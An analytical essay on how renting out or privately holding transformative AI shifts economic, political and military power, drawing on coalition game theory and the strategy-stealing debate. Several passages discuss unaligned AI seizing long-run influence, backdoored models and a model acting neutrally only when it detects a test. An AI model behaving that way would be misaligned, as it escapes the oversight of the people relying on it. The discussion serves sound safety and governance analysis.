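# Broad API access or private control of transformative AI: effects on the distribution of power

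## What rented access and private control mean

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A developer that builds such a system has to decide who else may use it. It can rent the system to others, such as hospitals, start-ups, foreign ministries and rival firms, or keep the strongest version for itself and a few partners. If the system can do most skilled work, such as writing software, drafting contracts, designing drugs and planning military campaigns, does this choice change who ends up with money, political office and armed force, and by how much?

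The leading AI developers already rent some models to the public and hold back stronger or less restricted ones. In late 2026, AI writes most of the code at these companies, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has not caused an economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so claims about power in a world where AI does most skilled work are still forecasts.

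### The basic terms

A model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data how to do things such as answer questions, write code or operate a computer. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. Compute is the chips and running time needed to train or use AI. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model.

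An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on its provider's computers. Rented access means paying to use a model, through an API or an app, without having a copy of it. Private control means that a model's owner keeps the strongest version for its own use or for partners it chooses.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can pay that, so the terms of access matter a great deal to everyone else.

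### From secret use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six steps from secrecy to open release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted (people can use the model only through a website or app), API, downloadable, and fully open (training data and code are included). At the closed extreme, only a small group in the company knows that the system exists. These steps mostly describe the technical means of access. The rule about who may use the model matters at least as much for the distribution of power, and classifying arrangements by that rule gives a slightly different range.

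| Arrangement | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secret internal use | Some of the developer's own staff | None that outsiders could name |
| Announced internal use | The developer's own staff | Google's Flamingo |
| Chosen partners | Organisations that the developer picks | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 |
| Vetted customers | Applicants whom the developer approves | OpenAI's GPT-3 in its early years |
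| General rental | Nearly anyone who pays and accepts the terms, in supported countries | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the weights and can run them | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 |

The top two rows are forms of internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation. One model can appear in several rows at once. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, shared an underlying model. The public rented Fable 5 with safeguards, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas.

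The rows also differ in whether the developer can reverse its decision. A provider can close an API, but as Bengio and colleagues stress, it can never recall weights it has published, because copies survive on other people's machines.

Some proposals would tie the level of access to the strength of the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would let people use deliberately limited systems anonymously, require users of stronger ones to register and prove their identity, and reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations and purposes. These limits are meant for safety, but they would also affect the distribution of power, because the smallest group of users would have the strongest AI.

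### Structured access

The theory behind the middle rows comes from *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that they can use. Publishing the file gives people both. Structured access lets them use the model without giving them the file or enough information to build a modified copy.

Rented access relies on two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the system, for what purposes, and with which capabilities. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls. Both work best when the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor requests, change the rules and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. Publishing only part of the information is a poor substitute. Researchers at Microsoft, worried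 about offensive output, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't get any output without that code, but those who found a substitute online could use the full model.

Shevlane also addressed the complaint that such controls centralise power in the hands of developers. He argued that open release lets each user use the technology as they like but gives nobody a say over how others use it. He added that wide availability does not necessarily help the weak most. Modern handcuffs, for example, help the police because the law permits the police to make arrests. These are good reasons to doubt that publishing a model spreads power evenly, but they do less to answer the complaint about developers' power. Shevlane accepted that structured access gives the developer power in practice, and that only a wider framework of governance, with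 governments or independent bodies setting the rules, would distribute it.

### Release is not yet access

People may be unable to use a model even if it is free to download. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a component available, from access, which covers whatever people need to use it. The paper sorts these needs along three axes. Resourcing is the hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, skills, licences, and rules on age or region. Utility is whether the system does anything useful for a given population, for instance in its language.

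Their example for resourcing is Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. Running it locally, even in a compressed form, takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before servers, electricity and staff. Running it at its original precision takes about $300,000 worth of chips. Outside firms rented out the same model for $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). At that price, $200,000 would have covered 40 billion tokens of input, with the model's answers charged separately. These are prices from early 2025, and smaller models run on a single chip or a personal computer. Still, many users of open-weight models will in practice rent them, but unlike many renters of closed models, they can choose between hosts.

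### What the owner has and the renter lacks

Renting lets a customer use a frontier model without paying to build one, though the model's owner keeps much of the control. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for its API customers, the customer owns what the model produces and Anthropic may not train on it.

Most of the difference between renting a model and controlling it comes from who holds the weights. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), people who hold the weights can inspect a model, adapt it, and run it on their own premises, even without a reliable internet connection. They can keep doing so whatever the developer later decides. Renters can do these things only as far as the provider allows, and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer or duplicate the service.

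Owners also have versions that they do not sell. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request and often use in their own research. An internal system may also have permissions that no outside customer gets, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. Customers who rent Fable 5, by contrast, have their requests filtered. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the filters flag cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Fable 5 then refuses the request or passes it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers lose little. But the filters affect some legitimate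 scientific and security work, and they cover distillation and AI development, which a customer would need in order to become an owner.

Whoever trains a model decides what it learns and what it refuses. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API (train it further on their own examples), but only within limits the provider sets. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using the service to build a competing product or train competing models.

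Renters have no guarantee of continued service. Anthropic may end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. It may suspend a customer for several reasons, including that serving the customer would materially raise its costs, and it accepts no liability for the resulting damage. It offers the service "as available", in supported regions only, and can change its published prices on 30 days' notice. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues add that the version of a model behind an API can change without notice. A company that builds its business on a rented model bears these risks. An owner still depends on others for things like chips and electricity, but no supplier can switch off the model itself.

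An AI provider can often see what its customers are doing with its models, but customers have no comparable view of how the provider uses its own AI. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, and customers need its approval for an exemption. Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days when they use its strongest models. Even for exempt customers, OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* makes an exception for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company retains for review and reporting.

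Finally, the owner of a model can use it before anyone else. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them, and some never to be released. Early internal use is close to unavoidable, since a model exists before anyone can sell it. It is much harder to say how long this head start lasts and what an owner can do with it.

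### Four questions for any arrangement

"Open" and "closed" are too coarse to sort these cases. Four questions do better:

1. Who may use the system? The answer may be a few employees, a list of partners, or nearly everyone in the supported countries.
2. How strong a version do they get? Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share a model, but their users cannot do the same things with it.
3. How much of it can they use? Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) gives a price of $10 per million input tokens, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this is double the price of the company's Opus models. Two customers with the same right to rent may differ a thousandfold in what they can afford to run.
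4. On whose terms? A developer, a government or an independent body may write the rules, and may or may not be able to change them overnight.

Writers on AI disagree about what counts as control. Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates concentration in developing AI, in providing it as a service, and in directing what it does. Barnett counts control as decentralised when billions of users direct AI systems through APIs, even if a few firms dominate development. In Shevlane's terms, those users have a freedom, while the provider keeps the power to set the rules. Both descriptions fit the same API, and which one matters more depends on how often the provider's rules would stop a customer from doing something that shifts power.

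### Power, and where it can concentrate

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this definition from the sociologist Max Weber. Such an ability can matter even if it is never used, because customers may take care not to offend a provider that could cut them off, even if it has never cut off anyone.

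Economic power comes from control over things that other people need in order to produce or earn, such as capital, jobs or AI itself. Political power is the ability to make rules that bind others, or to decide who makes them. Military power comes from force and the credible threat of it. Stead and Hobbs add power over what people know and believe, which often works through politics. Each form can help its holder gain another, but one can change without the others. For example, cheap rented AI might raise the income of small firms without changing the balance between armies.

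Stead and Hobbs also distinguish between unequal access to models and unequal advantage from them. In one of their examples, a developer makes its AI widely available but still captures almost all of the economic benefit. The number of users is therefore not enough to determine how power is distributed.

Power can become concentrated among the people within an organisation, among the organisations within a country, and among countries. Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an organisation's internal AI system toward harmful goals. Leaders have needed boards, officials and soldiers to carry out their decisions, and Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems could replace these people. Power is currently fairly dispersed among companies and countries. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* reports that no company earns as much as 1% of world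 GDP and no country earns more than a quarter.

Broad access to AI can make power more equal among firms but less equal among countries. If a single American company rented its best model to every firm in the world, those firms might compete on more even terms, but other governments might come to depend on a service that the US government could order the company to stop providing.

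## Theory: whether a majority can copy a minority's strategies

A small group with a powerful AI might use it to gain money, allies and territory faster than everyone else. If everyone else can rent the same AI, they can presumably do the same, and the small group gains nothing relative to them. An argument from game theory makes this precise and shows the conditions under which it holds.

### Taylor's coalition argument

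Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* studies contests over a fixed total. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action and then gets a share of zero or more, and the shares add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if the shares don't depend on who the players are, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

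Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the total on average, provided it knows how the other side chooses its actions. Suppose that k is 100, so that a coalition of 99 players faces one opponent. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The opponent has some policy for choosing an action, possibly a random one.
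2. Each of the 99 players adopts the same policy and applies it independently.
3. All 100 players now behave alike, and the rules treat them alike, so they all have the same expected share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so each player expects 1/100 and the coalition expects 99/100.

Against a larger minority, the coalition divides into blocks of the minority's size, and each block copies the minority. The blocks don't need to talk to each other, so the majority can be worse organised than its opponents and still get its share.

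The guarantee is weaker when the majority can't be divided evenly into blocks the size of the minority. Suppose that five people with a dollar each must choose red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and those who picked the other colour split the money. Two allies always pick different colours. If the other three all pick the same colour, they lose everything. If they split two and one, they pay $2 in total and get back $1.50. They therefore start with 60% of the money and end with at most 50%, because two of them can imitate the allied pair but the third has no partner. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds can get no more than half the total. The guarantee is therefore strong against a tiny minority but weaker against a large bloc.

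### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied the theorem to competition between humans and AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose that unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, and each acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, humans should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

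Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, as with money. Making money is the easiest strategy to copy, since an aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does and give the profits to the humans it works for.

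"Stealing" is a term from game theory for using a strategy that the other player could have used, and it doesn't require spying. Christiano admits that the assumption has no clean argument for it and "isn't really true", but thinks it is close enough to the truth to serve as a default while people look for ways it could fail.

### From unaligned AI to unequal access

Christiano was writing about unaligned AI against humans. AI companies and their customers do not come into it. The argument carries over to them in four steps:

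1. Replace the unaligned AI with a developer that holds 1% of the world's resources and has the best AI.
2. Divide everyone else into 99 groups with 1% each.
3. If every group can rent the developer's AI, each can ask it for the best way to use 1% of the world's resources. Each then has a strategy about as good as the developer's and can expect to keep its 1%.
4. If the groups cannot rent the AI, some of the developer's strategies are out of their reach, even if they know what those strategies are. The game is no longer symmetric, and Taylor's theorem promises them nothing.

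The blog post *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates the last step with two hedge funds. One earns high returns by training a machine-learning model on past market data. The other may know this and still be unable to copy it because it has no competent engineers. It could get the engineering ability it lacks by renting a strong AI.

The third step is less secure than it looks because the developer also supplies the other 99 groups. It collects their fees, writes the terms and can end the service, so its position is never quite equal to theirs. The fourth step shows that people without access lose a guarantee, but it doesn't show how much influence they lose.

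### How much a private advantage is worth

A simple model gives a rough answer. Suppose that AI multiplies what an actor can do with its resources, and that influence is divided in proportion to the result:

share of influence = (actor's resources × actor's AI multiplier) ÷ (the sum of the same product for all actors)

Take 100 actors with equal resources, and give those without the AI a multiplier of 1.

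| Who has what | Share of the best-equipped actor | Share of each other actor |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 rent the same AI | 1% | 1% |
| One has a tenfold multiplier, 99 have no AI | 10/109, about 9% | 1/109, about 0.9% |
| One has a hundredfold multiplier, 99 have no AI | 100/199, about 50% | 1/199, about 0.5% |
| One has a hundredfold multiplier, 99 rent a tenfold one | 100/1,090, about 9% | 10/1,090, about 0.9% |

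In the first row, everyone has the same multiplier, so it doesn't affect the shares, whether it is ten or ten thousand. The second and fourth rows give the same shares because only the ratio between the multipliers matters. A company that rents out a very good model while using one ten times better gains as much relative influence as it would with a tenfold multiplier if no one else had AI. Its customers are much more productive than they would be without AI, but their share of influence is no larger.

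The owner's starting share of resources also matters. An actor with 1% of all resources needs a 99-fold advantage to reach half of all influence, while an actor with 10% needs only a ninefold advantage. A private model is therefore more dangerous to the balance of power if a large state owns it than if a start-up does.

Access that is broad but not universal creates a different inequality. If 50 of the 100 actors rent a tenfold AI and the other 50 cannot, the renters' share of all influence rises from 50% to 91%. Each renter has less than 2%, so someone comparing companies would not see a concentration of power. But if a national border separated the renters from the non-renters, someone comparing countries would see one.

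The model treats influence as a single quantity, though economic, political and military power can change separately. It assumes that the same AI multiplies everyone's resources equally, which requires both value neutrality (the AI is equally useful for every goal) and equal ability to use it. It covers only one round, so it leaves out growth that compounds from year to year. It also leaves out fees, alliances and violence. Because it measures only shares, it doesn't show that an actor whose share falls from 1% to 0.5% may still be much richer than before.

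### When the winner takes everything

Influence may not be proportional to the product of each actor's resources and multiplier. In a patent race, for example, a small lead can win the whole prize. A model can represent such contests by raising each actor's product to an exponent before dividing by the total. Squaring it increases the share of an actor with a tenfold private advantage from 9% to 50%, and gives an actor with a hundredfold advantage 99%. As the exponent rises further, the strongest actor's share approaches 100%.

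Some writers expect AI itself to be such a contest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how the first actor to build a superintelligent system could use it to stop all other AI programmes by force, making its lead permanent. If that is possible, a modest advantage is enough to give the owner a permanent lead, and the 9% in the table greatly understates the danger.

Equal access helps less in these contests than Taylor's theorem might suggest, because the theorem is about averages. If 100 otherwise equal actors rent the same AI and compete for a single prize, each has a 1% chance of winning it and therefore an expected share of 1%. But one actor still ends up with the whole prize and the other 99 with nothing, so the outcome is just as concentrated as it would be if access were unequal.

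### Majorities can copy, and they can also forbid

Some strategies give influence to other people, for example by preferring to work with those who share one's values. Christiano notes that such a strategy is worth copying only if one's own values are at least as common as the other side's. A majority can therefore copy a minority's strategy of this kind, but not the reverse. If 1% of firms agree to trade only with each other, the other 99% can do the same and lose little, while the 1% are cut off from nearly the whole market.

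Taylor's post describes an extreme case in which the rules split the total among those who chose the most popular of 1,000 possible actions. A majority can secretly agree on one action at random. Each outsider then has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, so the majority takes almost everything. Christiano gives an example in which copying fails for another reason. A parliament with obscure rules may allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and that nobody else can use. The other members then need to be able to change the rules.

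Christiano also remarks that a large coalition does not have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. This may be the best reply to the claim that private control of AI must lead to domination. Governments can tax an AI company, regulate it, seize its data centres or refuse to sell it chips. In the model, 99 actors without AI have a combined weight of 99 if they act together. They outweigh an owner whose AI multiplies its weight by 10, but not one whose AI multiplies it by 100. The majority is therefore most able to intervene early on, when the need to do so is hardest to see. It also has to find out what the owner is doing, which is difficult if the best system is secret.

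### What wide rental does to the known weak points

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. Seven of them relate to access to AI, and renting AI out widely does not affect all seven in the same way.

Broad API access helps most with persuasion. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might win more converts than a set of subtle values. Its supporters would then have a strategy that nobody else could copy. A company that kept the most persuasive AI to itself would have a second advantage, which broad access would remove. But even if everyone could rent the same AI, the group with the simplest message might still win the most converts.

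Renting AI does little to help the majority coordinate. A few actors with clear, shared aims can work together efficiently, while the majority cannot form equally effective groups. Christiano was writing about AIs with explicit values, but five companies can also agree more easily than a billion customers can. Customers might narrow the gap by having rented AI negotiate for them. Christiano thinks people have reasonable remedies. They can pool resources and hold a lottery for control of them, share out what the pool produces, or retain a vote on how its managers use it. Many of these arrangements work best among people who already trust each other.

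Broad API access also doesn't change people's need to spend resources on living. In Christiano's example, an unaligned AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on future influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it. The AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, the same share it would have if its resources were multiplied by ten and both sides spent everything on influence. A company that reinvests all its profits has a similar advantage over households that spend most of their income on food and rent, even if the households use the same AI. Christiano expects this to be a one-time shift and adds that a majority could tax savers to reverse it.

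Christiano regards misaligned AI as the most important failure. If people can build clever AI but can't make it pursue their goals, it is useful only to someone who happens to share the AI's goals. Renting out such a model would not solve this and could make it worse, because more people would rely on it to manage their affairs. A rented model might also serve someone other than the renter. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* raises the possibility that an engineer or a cyberattack could put a backdoor, a hidden means of control, into a powerful system. A customer without the weights has little chance of finding one.

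The other three failures involve destruction. In the discussion under Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden observed that Taylor's argument only works if the total being competed for is fixed, but people can destroy part of it, or threaten to. Suppose 99% of actors want one thing and 1% want another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, while the majority would gain nothing from making the same threat. Christiano did not have a firm view of how serious this was but could imagine it being "a big deal". Renting the AI out widely makes the problem worse if the AI helps with weapons, because many more groups could then make a credible threat.

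Recklessness works similarly. Actors who don't mind risking catastrophe can use profitable, dangerous strategies that careful actors avoid, and rental makes those strategies available to more reckless actors. Christiano was not very worried, because he thought it was much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai replied that deliberate extinction then belonged on the list too, since some people would want to end all life to end suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

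Finally, human fragility matters less between owners and renters than in Christiano's original case. There, an AI that needs neither food nor air can threaten people with an engineered plague without facing a similar threat itself. Owners and renters are all human, so a plague could endanger both groups. But rented AI could help many more people make a plague, while also helping everyone else prepare for one. Which effect is larger depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to prevent or absorb an attack.

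These dangers are a reason for the safeguards on rented models, but the safeguards can also make the distribution of power more unequal. If they stop customers from doing useful work that the owner can still do, they increase the ratio of the owner's multiplier to everyone else's.

### Wei Dai's objections

Dai also objected to the assumption more directly. Several of these objections concern an AI that serves a human user, and they apply to someone who rents an AI as much as to humanity as a whole.

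One objection was that an unaligned AI might follow a long-term plan too complex for humans to recognise as a plan, so they would have nothing to copy. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use the same procedure that the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, rather than copy the strategy itself, and would arrive at something equally good. This is a fair answer, but it makes equal access to the AI more important, since people without a comparable AI cannot run the procedure.

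Dai then objected that people misjudge what will help them in the long run, so an AI that respects their mistakes will lose to one that plans for itself. Christiano answered that the user would ask for something like flexible influence to direct later, rather than give an instruction like "start a car company". Dai responded that the user might fail to see that a resource was valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation, or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano replied that a user who expects other people's resources to prove more useful will want the AI to gather the same ones.

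Dai answered with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman program may know that the program is getting the better position, but cannot use that knowledge without handing every move over to an equally strong program. Christiano had already said that there would be little time to continue, and this line of the exchange ends there.

The chess example applies to renters too. Two companies can rent the same AI and get very different results if one lets it decide everything and the other insists on understanding each decision first. The second company may lose because it is more cautious. Equal access would then put pressure on everyone to delegate more, and people who refused would gradually lose influence to those who delegated.

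Dai also raised time pressure. Flexible influence is valuable because its holders can decide later how to use it, but some important decisions may have to be made early. People who spend the early years gathering resources might be too late to use them to affect those decisions.

### Equal equipment, unequal values

Even perfect access might favour some values over others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this case in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*. In an arms race, both sides spend more than they would like and would gain from an agreement to stop. Carlsmith distinguishes this from a harder problem, in which one side's values make it a better competitor, so it has no reason to make such an agreement.

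Carlsmith's main example is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. In a race to settle the galaxies, agents with these values might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not do this, and would fall behind. More ordinary disadvantages include refusing to lie or steal, needing to protect vulnerable people, and thinking before acting.

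In answer to a question, Carlsmith conceded that whoever makes the argument can choose the rival value system. Any given value system probably has some rival that can outcompete it, but that rival may never appear in practice. Milder examples are harder to dismiss. If two firms rent the same AI and only one is willing to deceive its customers, the dishonest firm may grow faster unless the law stops it.

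Carlsmith proposes limiting some forms of competition, but warns that the control this requires could become tyrannical. A provider of rented AI could impose limits by refusing certain uses, but it would then be deciding which values can compete, and it might be a ruthless competitor itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on factors such as accountability and whether people can contest decisions.

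### What rented access needs in order to preserve the balance

Rented access leaves everyone's share of influence roughly unchanged only if customers get a model of similar quality to the owner's. A small gap does little harm when influence is proportional to resources and model quality. For example, an owner with 1% of resources and a model twice as good as everyone else's gets about 2% of the influence. In a winner-take-all contest, the same gap could decide who gets all of it.

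The majority also needs access to the model at about the same time as the minority. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leading countries or companies could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for instance by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or shaping regulation while they have the influence. Customers who get the same model a year later can use the same methods, but they can't obtain patents that others already hold.

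To copy a minority's strategies, the majority also needs enough compute. If everyone pays the same price, actors will buy compute roughly in proportion to their resources, and each actor's share of resources can stay the same. Those shares shift if the model's owner runs it at cost while charging others a large markup, or reserves most of the chips for itself.

Customers also need some knowledge of what others are doing. Taylor's coalition has to know its opponent's policy. Christiano's version requires less of this knowledge, because an equally good AI can find an equally good strategy on its own, but defending against a secret attack may still depend on knowing what the attack is. Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. A provider that can read its customers' requests can learn even more about what they are doing.

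Finally, the majority has to survive the first move to be able to copy it. If the best strategy is to disable every rival's computers without warning, the rivals cannot use it afterwards, even if they had thought of it too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack could disable an automated army or even give the attacker control of its weapons. An AI provider can make a much simpler first move against its own customers by switching off their access. Customers are safer from this if they have a second supplier or a copy of an open-weight model that is nearly as good.

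If all these conditions hold, rented access preserves the existing distribution of power, including its inequalities. An actor with 10% of the world's resources keeps 10% of the influence, and a person with no resources gains no influence, however good the AI is. Most people's main resource is their labour, which may lose value if AI can do the same work, so they could lose influence even while renting the same AI as everyone else.

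## Theory: why the same AI helps some users more than others

Equal access to an AI preserves everyone's share of influence only if the AI helps everyone equally. But the same AI might make one customer ten times as effective and another only twice as effective. It may be better at advancing some goals than others, and it may be more useful to people who already have money, data or staff to use with it.

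### Value neutrality

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of whether an AI serves different goals equally well. The AI is value-neutral if giving it to people with many different goals wouldn't shift resources towards some of those goals and away from others. Renting out an AI through an API comes close to this thought experiment, since the provider runs many copies of one model for customers who want different things.

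In simplified notation, the test has two parts:

gain(g) = value achieved for goal g with the AI − value achieved for g by doing nothing

non-neutrality = standard deviation of gain(g) across all the goals

The standard deviation measures how far the gains spread around their average. It is zero if the AI helps every goal equally, including when it helps none of them, so a neutral AI isn't necessarily useful.

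The test requires measuring gains on a common scale, which is hard for goals as different as profit and justice. Some goals are also more achievable than others. One reader pointed out that if the goals include building perpetual motion machines, any useful AI will look biased, because no AI can make progress on that goal.

Hubinger's revised test, in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), replaces the gain with "optimization power". This measures how rare an equally good plan would be among all possible plans. If choosing at random from the best fraction q of plans would do as well as the AI does, then:

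optimisation power = −log₂(q)

An AI has 3 bits of optimisation power for a goal if it does as well as a random choice from the best eighth of plans, and 10 bits if it does as well as a random choice from the best 1,024th. This measure makes easy and hard goals comparable, because 10 bits means the best 1,024th of plans for both. The AI passes the test if it has about the same number of bits for every goal that people might want it to pursue.

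Applying the test to a real model would be difficult. Someone has to decide which goals to include and how much weight to give each possible plan (Hubinger would give simple plans more). A model might also behave neutrally only when it detects a test. Hubinger answered a similar worry about the 2019 version by saying that the test should apply to the procedure inside the model, not to its output. API customers can't see inside the model, so they would have to trust the provider's account of the result.

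An obedient AI can still serve some of its user's goals better than others. Hubinger imagines an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money and also wants the world to be in good shape, but the AI is much better at making money. Pichai might give it more and more resources for that purpose without noticing that this harms his goal for the world in the long run. Competition from companies with similar AI might also leave Google little choice but to do this.

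### Goals that are easy to measure

Hubinger thought the training methods of the time favoured goals that are easy to measure. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains why. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or model Bob's behaviour and search for whatever would win his vote. Neither method is much use for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Helping him requires an understanding of what makes advice good.

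Christiano also notes that reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and that increasing someone's wealth on paper is easier than increasing their real control over resources. Machine learning widens these gaps because it can test a huge number of strategies against any result it can measure.

An AI that helps some customers more than others could shift power between them. Suppose an online retailer wants more sales and a school wants its pupils to become thoughtful adults. Each starts with 50 units of output, and both rent the same model at the same price. The AI triples the retailer's output to 150 and raises the school's by 20%, to 60. Both are better off, but the retailer's share of their combined output rises from 50% to about 71%. If the next model has the same effect, they reach 450 and 72, and the retailer's share rises to about 86%.

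The school could respond by seeking flexible influence, using the AI to raise money, which is easy to measure, and then spending the money on teaching. This would protect the school's share of money, but each dollar would still buy a smaller improvement in teaching than the retailer would get in sales. The school might also start to pursue what it can measure, such as exam scores, at the expense of what it wanted.

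The eventual size of the gap is uncertain. Christiano expected people to correct bad measures for a while, until the economy became too complex for human reasoning to keep up. Carl Shulman replied in a comment on the post that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like the manipulation of users for clicks. The bias comes from how developers train their models, so better training could reduce it.

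### Adding and multiplying

An AI that serves every goal equally well may still help rich users more than poor ones. Suppose one user can produce 10 units of something in a week and another can produce 1.

| What the AI does | Stronger user | Weaker user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Adds 5 units for each | 15 | 6 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Multiplies each by 5 | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 |
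| Multiplies the stronger by 5 and the weaker by 2 | 50 | 2 | 25 to 1 |

An AI makes users' shares of total output more equal if it adds the same amount to everyone's output, and leaves the shares unchanged if it multiplies everyone's output by the same factor. In the second case, the gap in the table still grows from 9 units to 45, which can also matter. If a takeover bid or a chip factory costs 40 units, neither user could afford it before the AI, but the stronger one can afterwards.

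AI mostly adds when its help is useful regardless of what the user owns. For example, it can explain a rental contract to a tenant, while a property lawyer would gain almost nothing from the same explanation. AI multiplies when the value of its help depends on the size of something the user already has. If it finds a way to cut costs by 2%, a company that spends $1 billion a year saves $20 million, while a shop that spends $100,000 saves $2,000.

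Complementary assets are the other things a user needs to profit from AI. Suppose a graduate student and a drug company each use a rented AI to find a promising medicine. The company can pay for clinical trials and already has a sales force. The student can sell the discovery, but if AI has made such discoveries common, buyers won't pay much for it. Most of the profit then goes to whoever can run the trials, because trials are still scarce.

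*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) makes this argument about capital in general: even if many people have similar access to knowledge, those with the most capital are best placed to act on it. The paper warns of a feedback loop in which investors pool their money and let a few people or AI agents decide how to use it, because that earns the highest return. But AI can also substitute for an asset the weaker user lacks. A founder who can't afford programmers gains more from an AI that writes software than does a company that already employs a thousand.

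People's abilities can be complementary assets too. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models tools that help people improve a piece of work step by step. The tools replace skill in carrying out the steps, so people who lack that skill can catch up. But in the model, the tools always complement the ability to recognise an opportunity to start or improve something. Two people who use the same AI to write software may therefore benefit very unequally if only one of them can tell which software people would pay for.

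Customers of the same provider may not get equally useful answers. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Inequality* (Puri and Veldkamp, 2025), companies that supply information profit most by matching its complexity to each customer's ability. Less able customers get material that does less to develop their thinking, so differences in ability may grow. The supporting data are anecdotal, but an AI provider that wants to keep customers happy could have the same incentive.

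### AI that assists and AI that works alone

The effect on workers also depends on whether AI can do a job or only give advice. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare the two in a model where every firm can use the same AI on equal terms. This makes it a good test of what broad access does by itself. It works as follows:

1. Each person has a knowledge level z between 0 and 1, which is the share of work problems that they can solve alone. A solved problem produces one unit of output.
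2. Workers who get stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, called a solver. Each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time.
3. One solver can therefore support 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z)) workers with knowledge z. If h is one half and the workers can solve half of their problems, one solver can support four of them.
4. Firms compete until none makes a profit.
5. AI arrives with a fixed knowledge level of its own. There is so much compute that human time is the bottleneck when people and AI work together.

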